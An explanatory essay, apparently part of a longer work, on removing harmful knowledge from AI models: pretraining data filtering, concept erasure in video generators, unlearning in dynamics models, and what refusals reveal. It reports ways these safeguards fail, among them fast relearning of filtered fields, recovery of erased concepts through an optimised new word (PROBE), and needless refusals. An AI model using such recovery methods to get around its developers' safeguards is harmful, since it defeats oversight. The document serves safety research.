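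Removing a model's knowledge of how hot oil behaves would probably harm its predictions much more than removing the fact of Wyatt's parentage, because hot oil matters to predictions about every kitchen, while Wyatt's parentage matters to questions about one family. It would be closer to leaving a whole field out of training. The model might still work out how hot oil behaves from how heat behaves elsewhere, which it could never do with an arbitrary fact such as the name of Wyatt's mother.

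## Leaving a whole field of knowledge out of training

Several groups have used data filtering to remove an entire field from a body of text, then trained language models from scratch on the rest. Most want to release a model that can't help anyone build a weapon. Their results are the best evidence that a model can lack knowledge of one field and still be competent at almost everything else, although the fields they removed are very different from kitchen fires.

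### Filtering by document and by token

In document filtering, a developer trains a classifier, a small model that scores each document for how much it concerns the unwanted field. The developer then deletes every document in the training set that scores above a threshold and trains the main model on the rest. A lower threshold removes more of the field but also more useful text, such as a history of London with a page on cholera.

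Token filtering filters out parts of a document rather than the whole document. A classifier scores each token in context, since "virus" may belong to medicine or to computer security. The developer can then handle the flagged tokens in two ways. With loss masking, the model receives them as input but isn't trained to predict them. With removal, the developer also replaces each one with a blank marker, so the model never receives the original token, but this leaves gaps in the sentences.

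In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) compared these methods. They chose medicine as the field to remove and biology as the neighbouring field to keep, because the small models they trained learn too little about real weapons for a test to detect any loss. They worked with tokens because models can learn from short fragments of text. GPT-2's developers trained it on English documents, but it learned some basic French from phrases quoted in them.

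Rathi and Radford labelled individual tokens using features inside an existing language model that respond to medical content. They marked a token as medical if at least two of these features responded strongly to it. They then extended the mark to neighbouring tokens that the features also responded to, so that the filter would remove all of "insert the catheter" and not just the last word. They used these labels to train a much smaller classifier, which took little enough compute to run on the full training set.

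The thresholds tested removed between 3 and 50 percent of all tokens. When both methods reduced a model's ability in medicine by the same amount, token filtering consistently reduced its ability in biology less than document filtering did.

### What a 7,000-fold slowdown means

Rathi and Radford trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and reported the effect of filtering as a compute slowdown. They measured a filtered model's loss on medical text and estimated how much compute (the amount of calculation used in training) an unfiltered model would need to reach the same loss. The slowdown is the filtered model's compute divided by that estimate. For the largest models, it was over 7,000 with token removal and about 30 with document filtering. The largest token-filtered model therefore predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth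 of the compute.

The slowdown was larger for larger models. To see why, suppose that loss on medical text falls with compute $C$ roughly as $A\,C^{-b}$ for unfiltered models and $A'\,C^{-b'}$ for filtered ones. If the slowdown is $s$, the unfiltered loss at $C/s$ equals the filtered loss at $C$, which gives

$$s = \left(\frac{A'}{A}\right)^{1/b} C^{\,1-b'/b}$$

In the experiments, $b'$ was smaller than $b$, so $s$ rises with $C$. Filtered models still get better at medical text as they grow, but unfiltered models improve faster.

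A 7,000-fold slowdown corresponds to a much smaller increase in loss, because loss falls slowly with compute. If every tenfold increase in compute cut the loss by 10 percent (an invented rate), a 7,000-fold slowdown would mean a loss about 50 percent higher. The 7,000-fold figure also seems to be an extrapolation. Rathi and Radford followed the standard recipe of increasing training data in proportion to model size, so compute grew with the square of size. Their largest model therefore used only about 870 times as much compute as their smallest, and none of their unfiltered models was weak enough to match the largest filtered model directly.

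The largest filtered models scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions, one Indian and one American. Token filtering also lowered their biology scores slightly, but they did as well as the unfiltered model in other sciences and in non-scientific subjects. Rathi and Radford then gave the models health questions that people often type into search engines, and had Claude Sonnet 4 judge the answers. Token filtering cut the correctness score at least tenfold. One filtered model wrote that "Bone cysts are a type of bacteria". Document filtering did less harm to the answers. An unfiltered model of this size has little medical knowledge either, so the scores started low.

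### Ignorance of biological threats

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) studied larger models and a more realistic hazard. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens and tried to remove knowledge related to biological weapons.

Their filter had two stages. The first looked for terms on a list that another language model had compiled from about 24,000 documents on the subject. More than 90 percent of the training documents contained too few of these terms to need further checking. The second stage was a classifier that checked whether the rest were about the subject. Running both stages took less than 1 percent of the compute used for training. For most of the training data, though, the researchers skipped the classifier and deleted everything the word list flagged, which was 8.4 percent of documents. They used the classifier for only one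 model, in a final phase of training on higher-quality text.

A model can beat chance on the standard multiple-choice test of this knowledge without having the knowledge, because always picking the longest answer gets 46 percent right, while random guessing gets 25 percent. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. In a second version of the test, they had the models rate each answer separately so that they couldn't compare answers. The filtered models performed at chance on this second version. On general knowledge, reading comprehension and everyday common sense, the filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered model.

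O'Brien and colleagues also tested whether training models on papers rewritten to contain false biology would work better than just leaving the subject out. It gave no convincing benefit and often raised the models' scores on the dangerous questions. They suspect that the false papers taught the models enough about the subject to make better guesses. A developer who tried to teach a model that hot oil never burns might have similar trouble.

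#### When the prompt supplies what is missing

Filtering did not keep models from using the missing information when it was in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues had a language model write 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. The questions were hard for a non-expert to answer without the abstract but trivial with it. The filtered models answered well when they were given the abstract.

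In gap inference the prompt also supplies evidence, but it doesn't normally contain the answer. Suppose a patient takes a pill at noon and has a rash by evening. A model trained without medical text may not have learned that this drug causes rashes. If the user also uploaded the leaflet from the packet, the model could probably link the rash to the pill, because it can still read and reason. The experiment shows that a filtered model can use an explanation it is given, but doesn't test whether the model can work one out from clues alone.

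### Whether a model has to know harm to refuse it

One objection to filtering is that a model needs to understand harmful material to refuse it. Research on toxic language supports this. According to Rathi and Radford, Longpre and colleagues (2024) and Li and colleagues (2025) found that models that had seen fewer examples of toxic text in training were worse at recognising it, and that it was harder to get them to refuse correctly.

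Rathi and Radford found the opposite for medicine. They trained their largest models to refuse health questions but answer ordinary requests, then tested them on new examples of both. The model trained with token removal refused health questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing notably more ordinary requests. The model trained with loss masking refused them slightly less often than the unfiltered model. The document-filtered model learned the task badly and refused ordinary requests almost as often as health questions.

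They suggest that token removal makes refusal easy to learn because the model only has to detect unfamiliar words. A question about kidney stones, for example, is full of tokens it never trained on. Toxic text can't be detected this way, because the model has seen most of its words in harmless sentences.

A further test supports this explanation. The filtered models could tell medical from non-medical tokens almost as well as the unfiltered model, but they had trouble telling neurology from infectious disease. This explanation might also account for document filtering's poor results. Document filtering leaves stray medical passages in the training data, which would make it harder for a model to tell familiar material from unfamiliar, though Rathi and Radford didn't test this.

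O'Brien and colleagues instead propose distinguishing knowledge from propensities, which are tendencies to behave in a certain way. Insulting someone takes no expertise, so a model can still do it after a developer removes most insults from its training data. Answering a question about a particular pathogen requires precise facts that appear in a small share of documents. The two explanations are compatible, since specialised knowledge usually comes with specialised words.

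By either account, a kitchen fire is more like toxic language than medicine. Even a model that has never seen anything burn would recognize the stove, the pan and the wall. The two scenes contain no sign that the explanation lies outside the model's training, so nothing in particular would make it refuse, and it could give the wrong answer with high confidence.

### How easily the knowledge comes back

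Filtered models can relearn a field quickly. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) tried to slow this relearning by combining document filtering with active suppression. They removed the most strongly medical documents, a fifth of the training data. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step of gradient ascent (training in reverse) on some of the removed documents.

The table shows results for models with about 1 billion parameters. The first three columns give the increase in loss on correct answers to test questions, compared with an unfiltered model. The last column shows how much medical research text a filtered model needed to predict such text as well as the unfiltered model.

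| Method | Medicine | Biology | Other subjects | Text needed to catch up (million tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 1.27 | 0.44 | 0.03 | 0.10 |
| Token filtering | 3.04 | 1.01 | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| Document filtering and suppression | 4.09 | 0.59 | 0.16 | 2.09 |

Suppression did the most damage to medicine, and it damaged biology less than token filtering did. Undoing it took 2.09 million tokens of text, about 20 times as much as undoing document filtering alone, but still only about 0.01 percent of what the model had trained on. Glarou and Jaggi caution that they haven't shown the method works for larger models or real hazards.

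The figure for document filtering is odd, because a hundred thousand tokens is about the length of a novel, which is too short to cover much of medicine. The model was probably learning how research papers are written as well as what they report, so matching the unfiltered model on this measure doesn't mean it had become as good at medicine.

Filtering is also vulnerable to classification errors. When Rathi and Radford deliberately flipped some of their classifier's labels, even a small increase in errors made filtering much less effective. Lowering the classifier's threshold can compensate by removing nearly everything in the field, but it also removes a lot of other material. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes getting good labels at scale as a critical challenge for filtering, and proposes an alternative that is less sensitive to errors. Training confines the unwanted knowledge to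 certain parts of the model, which the developer then deletes.

Even a perfect filter would not guarantee that a model never learns the filtered material. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, prove that removing information can't by itself certify that a model will be slow to relearn it, though they stress that filtering may still be useful. They also note that the safe data left in training can support the same task as the harmful data the developer removed.

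No one knows how often this happens in practice. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reviews the evidence and concludes that filtering can work well for entire fields of science or engineering, but less well for simple tendencies such as toxicity and for niche scientific topics. It lists as an open problem whether unsafe abilities can emerge from harmless data that passed a filter.

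### Arbitrary and derivable content

The answer probably depends on what the developer removes. Some content, such as a drug's dose, is information a model can't work out from anything else it knows. Researchers establish doses by trials, so a model that has never read the right dose for a drug can do little better than guess.

Other content is derivable, because it follows from knowledge the developer wants to keep. A model trained on how things fall and how hard concrete is can predict what happens when someone leans too far off a ladder, even without accident reports. Similarly, if an expensive bicycle left unlocked outside a station is gone by evening, a model can infer a theft from what people want and what they can get away with.

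The filtering studies mostly concern arbitrary facts. Medical exams, for example, cover which drug treats a condition or which organism causes it. One question used to test the models in *Deep Ignorance* is about which mutations appeared in a particular experiment.

The same studies give some reason to doubt that filtering would work for falls. O'Brien and colleagues' common-sense tests included PIQA, which covers everyday physical interactions. Their filtered models scored about as well on it as the unfiltered one, which is part of the evidence that filtering left them competent. But knowing how ordinary objects behave is also most of what a model needs to infer that someone fell off a ladder, so a filter that prevented the inference would probably lower the PIQA score too.

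#### Viral proteins

Viral proteins follow the same chemistry as all other proteins, so a model might be able to infer how they behave without being trained on any. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, tested this with models that learn to fill in missing parts of a protein's sequence. They trained some models on all kinds of protein and others on all but viral proteins. They then had each model rank mutations by their effect and measured the correlation between its ranking and laboratory results, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none.

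For the largest models, with 3 billion parameters, filtering lowered the correlation on viral proteins by 0.124 and barely changed it on other proteins. As the models grew from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, the filtered ones improved only 36 percent as much on viral proteins as the unfiltered ones. So the filtered models learned something about viruses from other proteins, but missed most of what they would have learned from the viral data.

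Filtering hurt predictions of stability (whether a mutated protein keeps its shape) less than predictions of fitness (roughly how well the virus does with the mutation). That fits the distinction, because a protein's shape depends on general chemistry, whereas fitness also depends on what a particular virus has to do. Most of the overall loss came from one family, the retroviruses, and predictions for some other families hardly changed.

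Maiwald and colleagues also found that harmless data could restore part of the ability. They gave a filtered model further training on laboratory results for non-viral proteins only. This closed 63 percent of its original gap with the unfiltered model on viral proteins and 33 percent on a separate set of tests. The same training also improved the unfiltered model, which stayed ahead.

#### Unsafe pictures from safe ones

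Image generators seem to need even less help to produce what was left out of their training. For *No Safe Dose* (2026), Friedrich, Helff and colleagues trained the same generator several times with different shares of images that a classifier had flagged as unsafe, for example for showing violence, nudity or weapons. When 1.2 percent of the training images were flagged, as in the original collection of about 8 million, 20.6 percent of the pictures generated in their test were unsafe. When they removed every flagged image, 16.6 percent were still unsafe. Almost all the unsafe pictures came from prompts written to elicit them. With ordinary prompts, about 1 percent of pictures were unsafe, whatever the training data.

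The researchers suggest that the generator builds unsafe scenes by combining things it learned from safe images. A kitchen knife, an angry face and a red stain can each appear in a harmless picture. But part of the effect has other causes. When Friedrich and colleagues removed every image that any of four classifiers flagged, the rate fell to 13.6 percent, so the first filter had probably missed some unsafe material. The generator also relied on a separately trained component to interpret prompts, and replacing that component with one designed for safety lowered the rate to 9.6 percent. The generator was also prompted for harm, so it only had to depict harm, which is easier than inferring it from two harmless-looking scenes.

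#### A gas nobody can smell

Leaving a field of knowledge out of training can prevent a model from predicting an accident but still let it infer afterwards that one happened. Suppose two people go to sleep in a closed room with a faulty gas heater, and in the morning neither can be woken. Carbon monoxide has no colour or smell, and everyday experience of heat and air gives no hint that it is poisonous. A model trained without medicine or chemistry would have little reason to expect harm if it saw only the evening scene. If it also saw the morning scene, it would infer that something terrible had happened overnight, even if it couldn't identify the cause.

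A model may also fail to work out something it could in principle derive. The toy car's model failed in this way, though it had far less to learn from than a general-purpose model.

A developer who wanted to remove derivable content would first have to find the data that models learn it from. Rathi and Radford point out that their classifier detects text about medical knowledge, which isn't quite the same as text that improves medical ability. The two overlap heavily in medicine but hardly at all for falls, because a model can learn about falling from dropped cups, wet leaves on steps and toddlers learning to walk. A filter for injuries would leave nearly all of that in the training data.

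## Removing harmful actions from video and dynamics models

A developer who can't keep falls out of the training data could train the model on everything and then try to remove its knowledge of falls. In image and video generators, this is called concept erasure, which means stopping the generator from producing a chosen kind of content. Most research on it concerns things visible in a single frame, such as nudity, a painter's style or a celebrity's face. Harmful events are mostly actions, and kicking a door, for example, uses the same legs and balance as walking up to it. Erasing the kick might therefore damage the model's knowledge of movement in general.

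### How a prompt becomes a video

A text-to-video diffusion model starts from random noise and turns it into a video in many small steps. During training, developers mix a real video $x_0$ with noise $\epsilon$ in varying proportions:

$$x_t = (1-t)\,x_0 + t\,\epsilon$$

The network receives the mixture, the value of $t$ and a description of the video, and learns to predict $\epsilon - x_0$, the direction from the clean video to the noise. To generate a new video, it starts from pure noise at $t=1$ and takes small steps opposite to the predicted direction until it reaches $t=0$.

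The prompt enters through attention layers, where each part of the video draws on the representations of the words. At every step the model makes one prediction with the prompt and another with a blank prompt, then exaggerates the difference between them:

$$v = v_{\text{blank}} + s\,(v_{\text{prompt}} - v_{\text{blank}})$$

A guidance scale $s$ above 1 makes the video follow the prompt more closely. A separate code marks each part of the video with its position in time, which gives the model the order of the frames.

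### Stopping time and blanking verbs

Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Motion Concept Unlearning in Video Diffusion Models*, looked for where the video generator Wan2.1 represents an action. In one experiment, they shrank the time code towards zero, so that the model treated all the frames as the same moment. The videos almost froze, losing the target action but also the movement of the camera and the background. Liu and Zhang judged this by eye, although a frozen video is easy to recognize. A developer can't use this method to remove an action such as kicking and still have a useful model.

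They also tried leaving the time code alone and removing the verb. In a prompt such as "A person kicks another person", they set the numbers representing "kicks" to zero wherever those numbers would affect the video. They then used a separate video-recognition model to score how strongly each video showed the action. The score fell for five of the six actions they tried, most for pushing, and rose slightly for punching. The results may be uneven because the text encoder processes the whole sentence at once, so the representations of the words around "punches" can contain part of its meaning.

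Since the verb seemed to offer a way to control the action, Liu and Zhang tried to make the change permanent. They adapted ESD, an established method for image generators that trains a model to move its prediction for an unwanted concept away from that concept. They ran it for 1,000 steps on each action. The training loss fell by about 97 percent, but the motion score fell for only three of the six actions. The table compares ESD with blanking the verb and with MUTE, a new method that Liu and Zhang developed. Each number is the drop in the motion score, so a negative number means the action became stronger.

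| Action | Verb blanked | ESD | MUTE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kick | 0.72 | 0.18 | 0.21 |
| Push | 1.53 | −0.05 | 0.98 |
| Bite | 1.07 | 1.64 | 1.79 |
| Punch | −0.10 | −0.67 | −0.08 |
| Slap | 0.42 | −0.30 | 2.83 |
| Headbutt | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.20 |
| Mean | 0.70 | 0.23 | 0.99 |

Liu and Zhang suggest that guidance restores much of what ESD removes. If the edit removes 80 percent of the difference that "kick" makes to the prediction, a guidance scale of 5 multiplies the remaining 20 percent until it is as large as the whole difference was before guidance. This is only one possible explanation, and they tested a single way of training ESD, so a version that uses more compute might do better.

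### Subtracting an action while the video forms

MUTE leaves the model's weights alone and intervenes at every step of generation, before guidance can amplify anything. It makes a third prediction from the same prompt, with the representation of the verb replaced by an average over the whole prompt. The difference between the ordinary prediction and this neutral one, $d = v_{\text{prompt}} - v_{\text{neutral}}$, estimates what the verb contributes. For "kicking", $d$ is large around the body and whatever it touches, and small in the background. MUTE turns the size of $d$ at each location into a mask $M$ between 0 and 1, and replaces the ordinary prediction with

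$$v_{\text{prompt}} - \alpha\, M\, d$$

Guidance then proceeds as usual. If $d$ captured the action perfectly, $\alpha = 1$ would be enough. Liu and Zhang use $\alpha = 5$, partly because some of the action leaks into other words. The extra prediction makes generation about 47 percent slower.

In one example, a person who would have kicked a door stands calmly in front of it. In another, a person who would have jumped on a cardboard box bends over it instead, and the box stays intact. Across 20 actions, including stabbing, shooting and choking, MUTE lowered the motion score by an average of 1.24, compared with 0.33 for ESD and 1.09 for VideoEraser, a method designed for objects and sexual content. Seventeen volunteers also compared MUTE with VideoEraser without knowing which was which. When they judged which method suppressed the action better, 58 percent of the votes went to MUTE, 12 percent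 went to VideoEraser, and the rest rated them similar.

The volunteers' votes are probably better evidence than the scores, which are very noisy. MUTE lowered the score for punching by 3.81 in the 20-action test, but raised it by 0.08 in the six-action test. Each action had at most three prompts. In the six-action test, blanking the verb did better than MUTE on kicks, pushes and headbutts. MUTE's higher average came mostly from slaps, and MUTE made the score for choking worse.

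As a control, Liu and Zhang replaced $d$ with a random direction of the same size on five of the actions. This lowered the score by 1.19, compared with 1.84 for MUTE. About two thirds of MUTE's effect may therefore come from disturbing the video rather than from removing the verb. MUTE's videos also differ a lot from the originals, averaging 0.31 on a measure of structural similarity where 1 means identical, though some difference is unavoidable when a person stands still instead of kicking.

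MUTE was less effective on a second generator, CogVideoX, which processes words and video in the same attention layers. The average motion score fell from 0.90 to 0.61, but the score rose for six of the 20 actions, including shooting.

### What happens to the rest of the movement

Liu and Zhang say that people in MUTE's videos still shift and sway naturally, but they judged this by eye too. In *EraseAnything++*, Fan, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured how erasure affected movement, although they erased nudity rather than an action. They generated videos with Open-Sora and used software that tracks how pixels move from frame to frame to calculate the "dynamic degree", the percentage of videos that contain real movement.

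| Method | Frames with nudity (%) | Videos with movement (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58.56 | 57.64 |
| SAFREE | 32.12 | 51.39 |
| Negative prompt | 36.00 | 48.61 |
| VideoEraser | 21.45 | 19.44 |
| T2VUnlearning | 19.73 | 44.72 |
| EraseAnything++ | 17.29 | 55.83 |

VideoEraser removed a lot of nudity, but it also reduced the number of videos with movement by about two thirds. Its output was often close to a still picture, in which the person never did what the prompt described. It still got the best smoothness score, because nearly identical frames have no jerky motion. T2VUnlearning sometimes removed the whole person along with the nudity.

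These results complicate the comparison between VideoEraser and MUTE. A method that stops all movement will also stop people from kicking, and Liu and Zhang's motion score measures only the kick. The faults they describe in VideoEraser are a shoe vanishing from a kicking foot and a phantom hand appearing on a box, and they don't report that it froze Wan2.1's videos. But if it did reduce movement there, its 1.09 would partly reflect that.

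Fan and colleagues' own method retrains a small part of the model. Each training step moves in the direction that best removes the concept, but the method adjusts that direction if it would damage other content by more than a set tolerance. Raising the tolerance from zero to the highest value they tried reduced the share of frames containing nudity from 24.9 to 14.3 percent, but it also reduced the share of videos with movement from 57.0 to 48.7 percent, even though nudity isn't a kind of movement. Erasing an action would presumably reduce movement more, because the training would have to change how bodies move.

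*CleanVideo* (Liao, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports almost no loss. Small modules added to the generator steer an unwanted concept towards a substitute, for example from "naked" to "clothed". Three gates control each module. One responds to where the concept appears in the picture, another to how far generation has progressed, and the third to the prompt. The module multiplies their values, so one nearly closed gate is enough to prevent the change.

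After Liao and colleagues erased nudity from CogVideoX-2B, all of its videos for unrelated prompts still contained movement, as they had before. On the larger CogVideoX-5B, the share fell from 100 to 95 percent. These figures are reassuring but not very sensitive, because a video can contain much less movement than before and still count. Of the smaller model's 16 quality scores, the score for recognisable human actions fell by the most points, from 0.94 to 0.90.

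Most of these tests had static targets, which make movement easier to preserve. Fan and colleagues included violence as a broad category, and their method lowered GPT-4o's toxicity rating from 77 to 37, but one cannot tell from this rating which actions disappeared or what replaced them. Liao and colleagues tested visible blood and gore and deliberately left out violent actions. The share of videos with blood in any sampled frame fell from 84 to 14 percent on only 24 prompts, and the share with gore fell from 91 to 35 percent on only 12. Their method needs a reliable substitute for whatever it removes, such as a clean shirt for a bloodstained one, and a stabbing has no obvious substitute.

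### What an erased model still contains

An erased generator may also retain the concept but stop showing it for ordinary prompts, much as a language model can deduce a fact its developer has removed. In *PROBE*, Xie, Zhang and Liu (2026) tested for this by inventing a new word. They used the original generator to make a few reference videos of the erased concept. Then they froze every weight in the erased generator and adjusted only the numbers representing the new word until it led the generator to reconstruct those videos. Finally, they put the word into new prompts and checked whether the concept came back.

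The erased concept came back to some extent with every erasure method tested, on three generators. Methods that changed model weights resisted its return better than methods that changed only the model's input. In some videos, the concept was missing from the early frames and gradually reappeared in later ones, so checking only the early frames would have missed it.

The researchers argue that because the weights never changed, anything the invented word recovers must already have been in them. This is mostly convincing, but a model might also assemble an erased concept from ordinary parts once the word specifies the right combination. The two cases are about equally bad for a developer. The test covered objects, sexual content and celebrities, but not actions. An action may be even easier to reassemble, since a generator that can still show a person raising a leg and a door flying open has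 most of what it needs to show a kick.

### Events that nobody named

All of this assumes that someone asked for the unwanted content. In the kitchen example, the user uploads pictures of a lit stove and a black wall and asks only for a steady camera. MUTE first checks the prompt for the target word. If the word isn't there, it generates the video as usual, so it would not prevent the fire. Any method that acts on the words for an action has the same limitation, because when the model infers the event from the pictures, there are no such words to act on.

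Some other methods depend less on the user's wording. Negative prompting replaces the blank prompt in the guidance formula with the unwanted concept, such as "fire", which pushes every video away from that concept whatever the user typed. But it was weak against actions, lowering the motion score by only 0.24 on average in Liu and Zhang's 20-action test. ESD changes the model's weights for all prompts, but it trains only on prompts that name the concept, so it doesn't directly discourage the model from generating a fire when the prompt doesn't mention one.

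CleanVideo goes further by including training prompts that imply nudity without naming it. The instructions for writing these prompts give the example of a person stepping out of the shower, with a substitute prompt that adds a towel. One of CleanVideo's gates also responds to the picture as it forms, which might in principle catch a fire that the prompt didn't mention. But the module needs all three gates to open, and the gate that responds to the prompt probably wouldn't open for "steady camera".

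Liao and colleagues tested HunyuanVideo with that gate fixed half open. The share of videos with nudity rose only from 7.5 to 7.8 percent, so the method seems to barely need the prompt gate to find its target. But motion smoothness fell from 95.7 to 89.4, probably because the module now intervened where it shouldn't have. A developer who wanted to catch events the prompt doesn't name might have to accept similar damage. The experiment is only suggestive, because the prompts still described nudity and the picture-based gate also receives the prompt.

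Fan and colleagues examined nudity that appears late in a video. For about a third of their detailed nudity prompts, the original generator produced nudity only after the first frame. Erasure worked about as well on these prompts, leaving nudity in 15.7 percent of frames, compared with 18.0 percent when it was present from the start. The nudity was somewhat more likely to return after a clean opening. The method therefore doesn't rely on detecting nudity in the first frame, but the prompts had already described the nudity.

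Researchers could test erasure on inferred events directly with a video generator that fills in the frames between a first and last frame. They would choose pairs of frames that suggest an accident, write prompts that don't mention it, and compare how often the generated frames show the accident before and after erasure. They would also need pairs with harmless explanations, to check that the model still fills those gaps correctly.

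Counting accidents wouldn't be enough, because the last frame still shows a black wall, and a generator with harmful actions erased has to get there from a clean one. It could cut away to the sky for an hour, which avoids depicting the fire without the model losing any of its understanding. It could also show soot spreading across the wall by itself. That video might score very well on smoothness and dynamic degree, but the model would have lost part of its understanding of what turns walls black, and the measures of movement in these studies would not detect the loss.

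### Cutting transitions out of a dynamics model

A latent dynamics model usually has no prompt to edit, so a developer who wants to remove something has to specify which transitions in the data to remove, each consisting of a state, an action and the next state. *ADE* (He and Zhang, 2026) introduces a way to remove them from DreamerV1, a world model that keeps a memory of what has happened so far.

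The experiments used three simulated bodies that learn to move: a two-legged cheetah, a walker and a one-legged hopper. Each model was trained on a million ordinary transitions plus some corrupted ones, which came in four versions. In the first, if the body took a certain action in an extreme and very unusual state, its velocity reversed, which would never happen in the normal simulation. In the second, a similar trigger produced an enormous false reward. The other two versions added 100,000 transitions recorded with a tenth of the normal friction or with double the body mass.

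The triggers are separate from normal behaviour, which makes them easier to remove. To use ADE, the developer must save summary statistics of the inputs to certain layers, such as their sums and the sums of their products, before discarding the training data. Subtracting the contribution of the corrupted transitions gives the statistics of the good data without revisiting that data. ADE uses these statistics to find the directions in which ordinary inputs vary and those in which they hardly vary.

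Suppose $f$ is one layer's output, $u$ its input, $\bar{u}$ the average ordinary input, and $P$ an operation that keeps only the ordinary directions. In the ideal case, the edited layer gives

$$f_{\text{new}}(u) = f\big(\bar{u} + P(u - \bar{u})\big)$$

$P$ does not change an ordinary input, so the prediction stays the same. If a trigger lies entirely in the unused directions, $P$ removes the whole deviation, and the layer responds as it would to an average input.

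#### Why zero is the wrong answer

A simpler edit would set the model's response to a trigger to zero. That can work in a classifier, where a zero output may mean that the model favors no class. In a dynamics model, the output often represents a velocity or a change in position, so zero means the body stops. The model would predict that a hopper in mid-jump hangs in the air. This error resembles VideoEraser's frozen videos, and it carries into later predictions because the model uses each prediction as the starting point for the next.

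He and Zhang compared ADE with a method that weakens the weights most involved in the corrupted data. Both methods completely stopped the hopper's velocity from reversing, so someone who checked only for this unwanted behaviour would have rated them equally. But over 50 steps of ordinary movement, the weakened model's squared error was 0.89, roughly four times the original model's 0.21, while ADE's was 0.20.

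A corrupted transition leaves traces in the model's memory for the rest of the episode, and these traces reach anything that reads the memory. ADE therefore treats everything after a corrupted step as possibly corrupted. It corrects the layers in order, starting with the input, and recalculates the memory before correcting the layers that depend on it.

#### When good and bad transitions share the same states

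A heavier hopper passes through much the same positions and speeds as a normal one, so its transitions don't lie in unused directions that could be cut away. In these cases, ADE uses the good data to recalculate what the prediction layers should output, and moves the layers towards that. It also weakens the patterns in the memory that are unusually strong in the bad data.

Some of the rival methods couldn't separate the two at all. On the walker with doubled mass, the best settings for two of them left every weight unchanged. ADE did better, but less consistently than it did with the triggers. It eliminated the velocity reversal on the cheetah and the hopper, and cut it on the walker from 91 to 8 percent of cases, the same rate as in a model trained only on good data. For doubled mass, He and Zhang used a score that compares the model's errors under altered and normal physics. ADE raised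 the cheetah's score from 0.05 to 0.85, close to the 0.86 of a model trained only on good data. It raised the hopper's from −0.06 to 0.33, about halfway to the corresponding model's 0.60.

The difference was larger in a single trial on a newer model, DreamerV3. ADE again removed the velocity reversal completely. But with doubled mass, the score rose only from −0.17 to zero, compared with 0.46 for a clean model, and the error over 50 steps didn't improve.

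#### Corrupted data and real accidents

He and Zhang tested their method on false or outdated physics in simulated bodies, and none of the transitions they removed was a harmful event. Some harmful events, such as an explosion in a warehouse, might be like the triggers. The explosion produces states that a warehouse robot never otherwise encounters, so an edit might remove it without affecting ordinary driving and lifting. A fall is more like the heavier hopper, because a person who stumbles and recovers passes through many of the same positions as one who falls.

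Removing real falls also differs from ADE's task in a way that no improvement in the method would change. ADE's corrupted transitions were wrong about the normal simulation, so deleting them made the model more accurate, and the good data supplied the right predictions to replace them. But a real fall is a correct transition, so when a walking robot is sliding on a wet floor and can no longer recover, the good data contains no better prediction. The developer would have to make one up, and the model would then be wrong every time the robot fell.

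## Inferring harm without showing it

A developer who can't remove a model's knowledge of fires could leave it in place and control what the model outputs. According to premise 4 of the argument, a model will show or act on whatever it infers unless its developers damage its competence, which implies that this approach won't work. The claim about showing is false in general, since a model can infer a fire without depicting it. Hiding the fire from the user doesn't necessarily make the model's predictions less accurate, but it can make the answer much worse.

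### Four ways to answer

Suppose the user uploads images of the lit stove and the black wall and asks for a video with a steady camera. The generator infers a fire, but its developer doesn't want it to show one.

The model could refuse, which would avoid a false claim about the kitchen but leave the user without a video. Google's *Veo 3 Tech Report* acknowledges that a video generator could comply with every content policy by refusing all requests, but would then fail its users.

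The video could cut away to the sky over the house, with a fire engine pulling in. Everything in it would fit what probably happened, and a filmmaker may even prefer it, since directors often keep violence off screen. But the user asked for a steady camera, and an insurer trying to work out where the fire started would learn almost nothing.

A language model could answer in general terms, saying for example that an accident in the kitchen damaged the wall. This is true, and it is enough for a relative to decide whether to phone. The model can still use its inference about the fire to make predictions, unlike the vague model discussed earlier, which had not inferred a fire.

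Finally, the generator could substitute a harmless event, such as a decorator painting the wall black while a fire crew trains outside. This would be acceptable as fiction, but it is a false account of what happened, and an insurer who believed it might reject a valid claim. The error could also spread if the model kept generating from its own video, because the next scene would follow from wet paint instead of burnt wiring. Labelling the video as fiction would remove most of the deception, but if the model used the label only for substitutions, viewers could infer from the label that something bad had happened.

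### What a refusal gives away

Refusals have the same problem. Suppose that 20 percent of the gaps users ask about have a harmful explanation, and that a model refuses 90 percent of those requests and 5 percent of the others. After a refusal, the probability of harm is

$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.2}{0.9 \times 0.2 + 0.05 \times 0.8} = \frac{0.18}{0.22} \approx 0.82$$

So a refusal raises the probability from 20 percent to about 82 percent, and an answer lowers it to about 2.6 percent.

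In the burnt kitchen example, the user has already seen the soot and learns little from a refusal. The information a refusal leaks matters more when the model detects something the user has missed. A woman might upload two photos of her father's hallway, taken a day apart, without noticing that the rug has moved and his phone is on the floor. The model detects both changes and infers a fall. If she knows how the model behaves, a refusal should worry her, but telling her about the possible fall would be much more useful.

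Some commercial systems return information about what they block. According to Google Cloud's *Responsible AI and usage guidelines*, an error message from Veo may include a support code for a category such as violence, hate or sexual content. If Veo returns fewer videos than the user requested, its filters have blocked some. Someone who asked for four videos and got one could reasonably guess that most of the model's attempts contained something objectionable. Google has a good reason to share this information, since a customer whose harmless request failed needs to know why.

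To stop refusals from leaking any information, a developer would have to make the model refuse harmless and harmful requests equally often, which in the example means refusing 90 percent of all requests. Refusing 22.5 percent of the harmless requests would reduce the leak by holding the probability of harm after a refusal to 50 percent, but it would produce 4.5 times as many needless refusals. Cutting away leaks information in the same way if the model does it only when it has inferred harm.

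How much this matters depends on what the developer wants to prevent. A refusal does stop graphic depictions, such as an image of a burnt body, even if everyone concludes that somebody died. For accidents and assaults, most developers probably care mainly about preventing such depictions. Leaks are a more serious problem with instructions for making a weapon, because the information itself is dangerous.

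### Trading leakage against usefulness

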